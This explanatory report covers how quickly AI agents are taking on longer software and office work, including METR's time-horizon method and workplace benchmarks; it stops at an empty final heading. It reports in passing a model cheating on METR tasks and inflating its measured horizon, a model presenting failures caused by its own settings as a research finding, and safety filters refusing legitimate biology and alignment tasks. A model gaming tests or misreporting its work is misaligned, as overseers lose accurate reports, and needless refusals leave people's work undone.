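# How fast AI will take on higher-value engineering and enterprise work, and what limits the pace

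## What it means for AI to move up the stack

Engineers use "the stack" for the layers that make up a computer system, with hardware at the bottom and the product a customer sees at the top. The phrase is used more loosely for AI at work. AI moves up the stack when it takes on longer, less fully specified and more valuable work, such as completing a whole project instead of supplying a line of code, or running a department instead of drafting an email. This has gone furthest in software, and much of the evidence comes from there.

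### From autocomplete to agents

In 2021 the code-hosting company GitHub released Copilot, an assistant inside the programmer's editor that ran on OpenAI's Codex model. According to Aalto University's *History and Evolution of Web Development*, it went beyond ordinary autocomplete by suggesting entire functions from a plain-language comment. The programmer still accepted or rejected every suggestion. With the chat-based tools that came next, a programmer could describe a feature and get back a full draft.

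Devin, released in 2024, took a whole task and worked through it alone. It raised the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, from 1.96% to 13.86%. A year later, coding agents routinely completed more than 80% of the same tasks, according to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI, GitHub, Google and Anthropic each launched or upgraded a coding agent within one week of May 2025, according to TechRadar's *The three generations of AI coding tools* (2025). Agents now produce so many pull requests, which are proposed changes for someone to review, that *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes them as flooding code repositories. By September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems carried out well-defined research tasks that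 would take a skilled researcher a few days.

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a browser or a company's software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The scaffolding carries out the action and feeds back the result, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. Older coding assistants worked from the surrounding code that the editor had picked out for them, whereas an agent searches the code base for what it needs. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) treats this difference as central.

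Some definitions, such as the one in the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), add that an agent acts with little or no human oversight. It seems better to leave that out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five levels of autonomy based on the user's role, and treats the choice among them as a design decision, separate from the model's capabilities. For example, a firm can require an agent that could write a whole feature unaided to ask permission before it touches each file.

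Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and adjusting it towards whatever earned a high score. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after training. Agents need a lot of it because an agent that works for six hours calls the model again at every step.

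### Four properties of a piece of work

How hard a piece of work is to hand over to AI depends on how long it takes, how fully the request specifies the result, how much context the work needs, and how serious a mistake would be.

Length here means the time a skilled person would need. It is the easiest of the four to quantify, and the nonprofit evaluator METR uses it to define "time horizons", the task lengths at which agents succeed with a stated probability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure.

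Specification is how much a request settles in advance. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun and engaging. The model built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, which Mollick thought would have taken people months. The model could handle a task of that length, but its first version was an accurate, joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and its next was a children's game about ringing bells. It fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them unprompted. Mollick found it hard to tell whether the model had poor taste or he had failed to say what he wanted, and with a request like "fun and engaging" there may be no right answer.

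Context is what a worker must know about a particular firm, its systems and its past decisions. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), real software maintenance depends on implicit requirements, existing conventions and undocumented links between parts of a program. A model starts without this knowledge, as does even a brilliant new employee.

When judging work, people are most tempted to overlook how much harm a mistake could do. Changing a tax rate in a billing system takes one line and leaves nothing to interpretation, yet an error in that line puts a wrong amount on every bill. A clear definition makes errors easier to catch, but it doesn't reduce the harm from one that gets through. Clarity is therefore not enough to decide where work belongs, though Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells coding agents, argues in an essay on delegating to agents that it matters more than the work's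 importance. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) takes a more careful approach. It recommends judging the maturity of coding agents separately for each class of task, and it lists safety-critical systems, along with ambiguous requirements and novel design, as work that needs stronger human supervision.

The four properties tend to rise together, so a single word like "harder" is usually enough, but a task can be high in one and low in another. Translating a large program into another programming language can take a team a year, yet the task is almost fully specified because the new program must do what the old one does. Setting next year's prices might take an afternoon, with almost everything left open and a lot of money depending on the decision.

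### Two ladders

A hypothetical insurer serves as the example at each level. It bills customers in several US states from an ageing computer system, whose tax module calculates the taxes and levies on each premium. The engineering levels, from lowest to highest, are as follows.

| Rung | Example at the insurer | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A line of code | Multiply the premium by the tax rate | Almost nothing |
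| A function | Given a policy, a state and a date, return the tax due | How to arrange the calculation |
| A bug fix | Refunds on cancelled policies come out a cent wrong; find the cause and repair it | Where the fault lies |
| A feature | Add a new state levy to every bill, from data entry to printed invoice | The design, across several parts of the program |
| A system | Replace the whole tax module while billing carries on | Structure, order of work, treatment of odd cases |
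| The decision what to build | Rewrite the module, buy one, or leave it alone | The goal itself |

Enterprise work, the office work of a large organisation, has fewer recognised rungs.

| Rung | Example at the insurer | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A draft | Reply to a customer who disputes a charge | Wording |
| A complete document | A memo explaining the quarter's tax payments, with every figure traced to the ledger | Which facts matter, and where to find them |
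| A workflow | Take each billing dispute from complaint through investigation to refund or refusal | What to do when a case fits no rule |
| Responsibility for a business function | Run billing for a year, within the law and at an agreed cost | Nearly everything except the result |

This order is typical but has exceptions. A difficult bug can take longer to find than a small feature takes to write. The steps are also unevenly spaced, and the last step on each ladder differs in kind from the others because it includes choosing the work as well as doing it.

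Microsoft's essay describes how an engineer's role changes as AI takes on more of the work. The engineer is at first an author who accepts suggested lines, then an editor of whole drafts, then a director who hands over a specified task and judges the finished product, and finally an orchestrator who runs several agents against a shared list of outstanding work. Microsoft expects other office functions to go through the same sequence in months, compared with about four years for software, provided they first define good work and make it measurable. This is a demanding condition for departments such as legal and marketing, whose work doesn't come with tests as code does.

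In engineering, OpenAI's researchers now give AI well-defined jobs worth days of work, while people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The highest-level work therefore remains with people, even at one of the companies with the most reason to automate it. The evidence on enterprise work is thinner. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives about public projects before they went out to bid, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. However, he stopped the experiment before the business opened, so it tested whether the model could plan a business but not whether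 it could run one. He guessed that AI probably can't yet run a business consistently and independently.

### Capability, use and results

Discussions of the speed of AI often mix up three quantities that change at different rates: what models can do in tests, what firms use them for, and what effect they have on measured output or cost. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly separated AI methods, applications and adoption, and argued that large economic effects would take decades. The distinction does not depend on that forecast. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matched the stages with suitable measures: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies (which compare people working with and without a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later stage in which organisations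 adapt.

AI can do more work than people use it for. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) tested agents on scenarios drawn from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks, and found that the share they completed correctly was larger than the share of work for which people had adopted AI. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because the adoption figure comes from chat logs that predate the newest models.

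Figures published in 2026 for the share of firms using AI range from under a fifth to more than two thirds. Much of the spread comes from who answers and how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau asks a national sample of businesses about the previous two weeks. Its working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. The share of firms had reached 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more employees, it was 40.7% in the averages Willison (2026) calculated from the Bureau's data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, using data from the payments company Ramp, and puts the share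 at more than half. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

Wording alone can change these numbers a lot. Until November 2025, the Census question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". When the Bureau widened it to any business function, measured use rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence", and added a note that this was formerly called AI.

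None of these percentages shows how far up the ladder AI has moved. The insurer would count as a user if one clerk had asked a chatbot to polish a letter in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used generative AI mostly for writing, document analysis and information search. These tasks are on the lower rungs of the enterprise ladder. The paper also reports that, of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to augment tasks that people still did.

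Results lag further behind. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, but on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Their reports are decent evidence that a firm can use AI for years without any effect showing in its accounts, but weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the period surveyed mostly predates capable agents. *Position: Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (2026) gives some reasons for the lack of effect, including the mix of staff, the time people take to learn the tools and their incentives to use them well.

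Even specialists have to work to keep the three apart. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation was running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. As Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, the figure measures how long agents ran, in eight-hour units, and so belongs under use. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds a full workday to it, so the figure does not show that research is several times faster. The economist Daron Acemoglu keeps the quantities separate. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports an October 2026 interview in which he conceded that agents had arrived faster than he expected and maintained, without contradiction, that adoption in production was still slow.

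### Four hundred hours at the insurer

Suppose the insurer rewrites its tax module, a job on the "system" rung. The project takes several people 400 working hours in total.

| Step | Hours | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 60 | Establish what the old module does, what the law now requires, and which oddities to keep |
| Coding | 160 | Write the new module and connect it to the billing system |
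| Testing | 60 | Run old and new side by side on past bills and explain each difference |
| Review and security | 50 | Have other engineers read the code and look for ways to abuse it |
| Data access and approvals | 40 | Obtain customer records for testing, and sign-off from the tax, legal and compliance staff |
| Rollout and training | 30 | Switch over state by state and teach the billing staff what has changed |

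Coding is the largest item and the one for which AI tools have the longest record, but it makes up only 40% of the hours, so even instant coding would leave 240. Specification takes 60 hours because the old module's behaviour is partly undocumented, and somebody in the tax department may be the only person who remembers why one state rounds up. Review takes 50 hours because a mistake would reach every customer. Testing can be partly automated. A computer can compare a million old bills with a million new ones overnight, but when two differ, someone still has to find out which, if either, is right.

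The table counts hours of work, but the elapsed time can be much longer. Forty hours of obtaining access and approvals could easily take two months, most of it spent waiting for replies.

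## How long a software task AI agents can finish

The coding on the insurer's tax module would take people 160 hours. METR's time horizon is meant to estimate whether an agent could do a job of that length by itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, the best models' 50% time horizon reached about a working week.

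Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean the model runs for 40 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Timing people, then agents

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has full instructions and an automatic test of success. It must also be one coherent piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand separate one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

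To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do it as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than an ordinary average. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher usually estimates the time.

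The agent then attempts every task six to eight times, and each run either passes or fails. People check the suspicious runs, and under the standard rule, a run counts as a failure if the agent cheated.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time, so that going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty. METR uses the logistic curve:

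p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and p is the probability that the agent succeeds. The fitting procedure picks h and β for each model so that the curve matches that model's passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

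80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Many tasks are similar, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. It calculates the confidence interval by repeating the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to the curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. The formula then gives a 70% chance of success on a three-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task. The 80% horizon is about 71 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. By the same formula, the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

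The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies widely from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's original collection of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it had failed.

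### From seven months to under four

METR reported in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents can finish had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of test tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

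The models were mostly the same, so the faster pace came largely from the change of tasks. The new collection lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for the newer GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new collection an improvement but acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
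|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures in the first four rows are from January, and the last is from March, after METR corrected a statistical mistake that had modestly inflated recent time horizons.

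By May 2026 these tasks were becoming too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks and estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9 months), which is about a tenfold increase each year. The update also included a few judgement-heavy tasks, on which models still performed worse than people. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

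In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but her median was 24 because the pace might have picked up, and she gave only about a one-in-five chance to anything above 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and by November the best models were at about 40. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks changed, but the result favours the faster trend over the seven-month one.

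### Extrapolating to 200 hours

A working week is 40 hours, and five weeks is 200, somewhat more than the coding on the insurer's module. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes log₂(200/40), or 2.3 doublings. The dates below count from 20 November 2026, when METR published the update. Counting from the release of the models it measured would make each date a little earlier.

| Doubling time | Months needed | 50% horizon reaches 200 hours |
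|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (low end of the interval) | 4.9 | April 2027 |
| 3.6 months (central estimate) | 8.4 | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months (high end of the interval) | 11.4 | Around the start of November 2027 |
| 7 months (the March 2025 trend) | 16.3 | March 2028 |

All four rows assume that growth stays exponential. METR defends this assumption by noting that an exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose growth rate would itself keep rising. An S-shaped curve is a poor choice while there is no sign of slowing, because small differences in the early data then produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to describe past growth with an exponential, but growth could still slow next year.

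The insurer would presumably want a success rate above 50%. With the slope in the worked example, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, and at the November pace a tenfold increase takes a year. The 80% horizon would therefore reach 200 hours in about July 2028, a year after the 50% horizon. A steeper curve would shorten the delay, and the slope is one of the less certain parts of the fit. The two horizons can also move separately for a while. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, against 173 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter, at 27 minutes against 32.

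### How firm the numbers are

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far a single decision about scoring can move a horizon. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. The January collection of tasks then gave three answers:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
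| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The gap between the first and last rows is more than four and a half doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the November pace. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. OpenAI had a right to review and approve the published account, but METR says this did not lead it to change any conclusions.

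Even when no model cheats, the measured horizons of the best models depend on a small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most. It argues that one or two extra successes there would lengthen a horizon significantly, and that a developer could get them by training on similar machine learning and cybersecurity problems. METR has since added longer tasks, and it keeps most of the collection private, but a few tasks can still change the results considerably. When METR dropped the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to just over seven. Four machine learning problems accounted for almost all of the difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these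 tasks, and METR believes that the high scores are genuine.

The human times are uncertain as well. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. According to Faisal, most of the times in the November collection are estimates too. Estimates are hard to avoid, because timing these tasks means paying skilled people to spend weeks on each one, and some of them would fail. METR calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length was overestimated, which makes the models that complete them look more capable. Correcting for this might lower the best horizons by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

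A different correction raises METR's time horizon estimates, which leave out failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those attempts lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. The reasoning is that a task some skilled people fail is probably harder than the times of those who succeed suggest. METR (2026) defends the omission by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Both arguments seem reasonable, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

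The doubling time is much less sensitive to these uncertainties than the horizon. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, so if the true horizon in November was 17 hours instead of 40, it would reach 200 hours about four months later than otherwise, in the last weeks of 2027. The doubling time itself could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

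The estimated time horizons depend on the choice of curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR replaced every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Across a range of reasonable curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

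Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian uses data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30, then climbs steadily. Getting from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at the bottom of the flat stretch in 2023, so some of the apparent speed of the next two years came from moving to tasks that were longer but not much harder. The objection applies less to later progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat stretch at one hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, a doubling about every three months. That is a rough calculation from two uncertain points, but it doesn't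 suggest that progress slowed after the flat stretch.

Length may also miss part of what makes a task hard, so it would help to record what each task costs to complete alongside human time. Once tasks last for weeks, cost may even be easier to measure than human time, because nobody would have to do the whole job without AI.

### A newcomer's hours

METR measures how long tasks take skilled people who have never seen the project before. It therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor could complete in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time, and METR says its figures probably overestimate how long experts would take in their own jobs.

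This shortens an agent's effective horizon at the insurer. Suppose the 160 hours of coding is an estimate for the firm's own engineers, who have maintained the billing system for years. A contractor new to the system might need 300. An agent's horizon should be compared with the contractor's figure, so it would have to double almost once more after reaching 160 hours. Even this comparison favors the agent, because METR's tasks include all the information needed to do them. The insurer's job doesn't include the reasons for the old module's undocumented quirks, and an agent can't find them by working longer.

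*The “Length” of “Horizons”* takes the objection further, arguing that shovelling a canal across Mexico, factoring an enormous number and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult in different ways, so hours may not measure them all on one scale. METR largely agrees. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A one-week horizon therefore describes self-contained software tasks, and it would be a mistake to apply it to billing disputes or price setting.

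The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart doesn't carry over even to software and research work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons that others had extrapolated from METR's chart using the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

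The comparison is with other people's extrapolations, not METR's measurements, so it can't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but it does caution against reading the chart as a forecast of ordinary work. An 80% horizon is also a severe test for real requests. If one request in five is impossible, perhaps because it rests on a false assumption or lacks a necessary file, no agent can exceed 80% at any length. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. METR accepts that there is a gap. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their scores drop substantially when the whole result counts, not only the automatic test. Naam and METR therefore disagree less than the title of Naam's essay suggests. For an employer, the size of the gap and whether it is closing matter more than the exact horizon.

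### Whether the pace can last

METR's chart is one piece of evidence for a faster pace. Another comes from the research group Epoch AI, which looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

Reinforcement learning drove much of this progress, but it may also be a reason to expect a slowdown. Companies can quickly raise its share of their computing budgets while that share is small, but the share can't keep growing once it is large. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, predicted for this reason that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figure is inconclusive. A doubling every 3.6 months is slower than the 2.9 months (89 days) that METR calculated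 in January for models since 2024, but the two figures come from different tasks, and 2.9 months is well within the new interval. The old seven-month pace is outside that interval, so a return to it had not shown up by November 2026.

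## How AI agents do on whole professional assignments

METR's time horizon covers self-contained software tasks, which a program can usually grade. Much professional work instead produces something like a floor plan, a contract or a slide deck, which a client or manager accepts or sends back. Several groups have built tests from whole assignments like these. In 2026, the best agents scored from 16% to 70% across these tests, and differences in how the tests work explain much of that range.

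### Matching an expert, satisfying a client

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on work from 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work. For each task, the model receives a request, often with reference files, and has to return the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

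For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. A single comparison took over an hour. In the first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Graders may sometimes have guessed which file came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The result is more than a year old, and Opus 4.1 has had several successors.

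The 47.6% includes ties. GDPval's public leaderboard also gives the share of outright wins, which Epoch AI charts by default. Both scores compare a model's work with one professional's and don't measure whether a client would accept it.

The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI agents can do freelance projects well enough for a client to accept the work. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 28.9 hours and $633. The agent gets the client's brief and input files. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would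 accept it as at least equally good.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found that the best agent of October 2025 met this standard on six of 240 projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met it on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that early reports gave 16.1% because evaluators had graded only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Three of the other 22 apparently passed later.

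Better models account for only part of the sixfold increase. In the first round each agent could spend at most $30 per project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs to work with. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first then revised it. It's hard to say how much these changes contributed, though a firm that wanted the work done would presumably use the better set-up too.

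The index also shows that the time horizon is far from a general measure. Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They still could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours.

### Exams and simulated workdays

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 1,490 tasks across 55 fields, led from the University of California, Berkeley. More than 250 experts helped to turn projects they had already completed into tasks, many of which originally took days or weeks. The paper's example of a suitable task is to move a running cheetah into the video of a different race, which means tracking the animal, cutting it out, placing it in the new scene and matching the colours.

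The agent gets a task description, input files and a virtual computer with the necessary software, and has up to five hours to finish. A program usually grades the result by comparing it with an expert's reference version. When only a model can judge the result, as with a video clip, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code adds up the answers. Each task is scored from zero to one, and the agent passes only if it scores one.

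The strongest combination in the June 2026 paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its coding agent, Codex, passed 24.0% of the public tasks overall, 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. The same combination scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Sun and colleagues traced about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents without specialised knowledge tended to improvise a script when the job called for the profession's own software.

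GDPx is narrower and harder by design. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, worked with 14 specialised data suppliers to produce 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and AI research itself. The firm says it chose fields where the most capable models would have the most impact, because much ordinary work can't justify their price (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 12%, when the test came out on 1 November 2026. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

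These totals understate what some models can do, because safety filters sometimes stopped them from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment research, and an unattempted task earns nothing. SemiAnalysis therefore publishes a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit. It considers either ranking defensible. The first ranking is more useful to a biotechnology firm, because a refusal leaves the firm's work undone.

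*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests something closer to an actual job. The agent works a nine-hour day at one of 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It has to handle routine duties as new events arrive while advancing a project whose parts only colleagues can complete. A program checks the business outcomes, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. The day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited.

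In these first results, from December 2026, Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The best score is impressive under such a strict rule, but ORGWorld's office is orderly. Colleagues there follow scripts written in advance, according to *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test. The company's procedures are also in a handbook, while some of the insurer's rules are not.

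### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do regularly, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. Epoch marked the work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

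Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for changes on every task.

The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. One assignment involved a pilot experiment (a small trial before a full study) on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, the limit on how much text those models could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the write-up could easily have believed it, because the mistake was in the settings and the conclusion followed from the data.

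The design task went wrong more visibly. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to copy, but it put too much information in its graphic. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, none of which met the employee standard. The six included the two models in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

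Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it drops each task that AI masters, the average score could stay near 65% while AI does more of the office's work.

Epoch's test is a small sample, with eleven tasks from one research group, and Epoch is an unusual workplace because few others study AI. But the test has an advantage over the larger ones because Epoch knows what it would accept from its own staff, while the evaluators for the Remote Labor Index have to imagine what a reasonable client would accept.

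### Why similar models get such different scores

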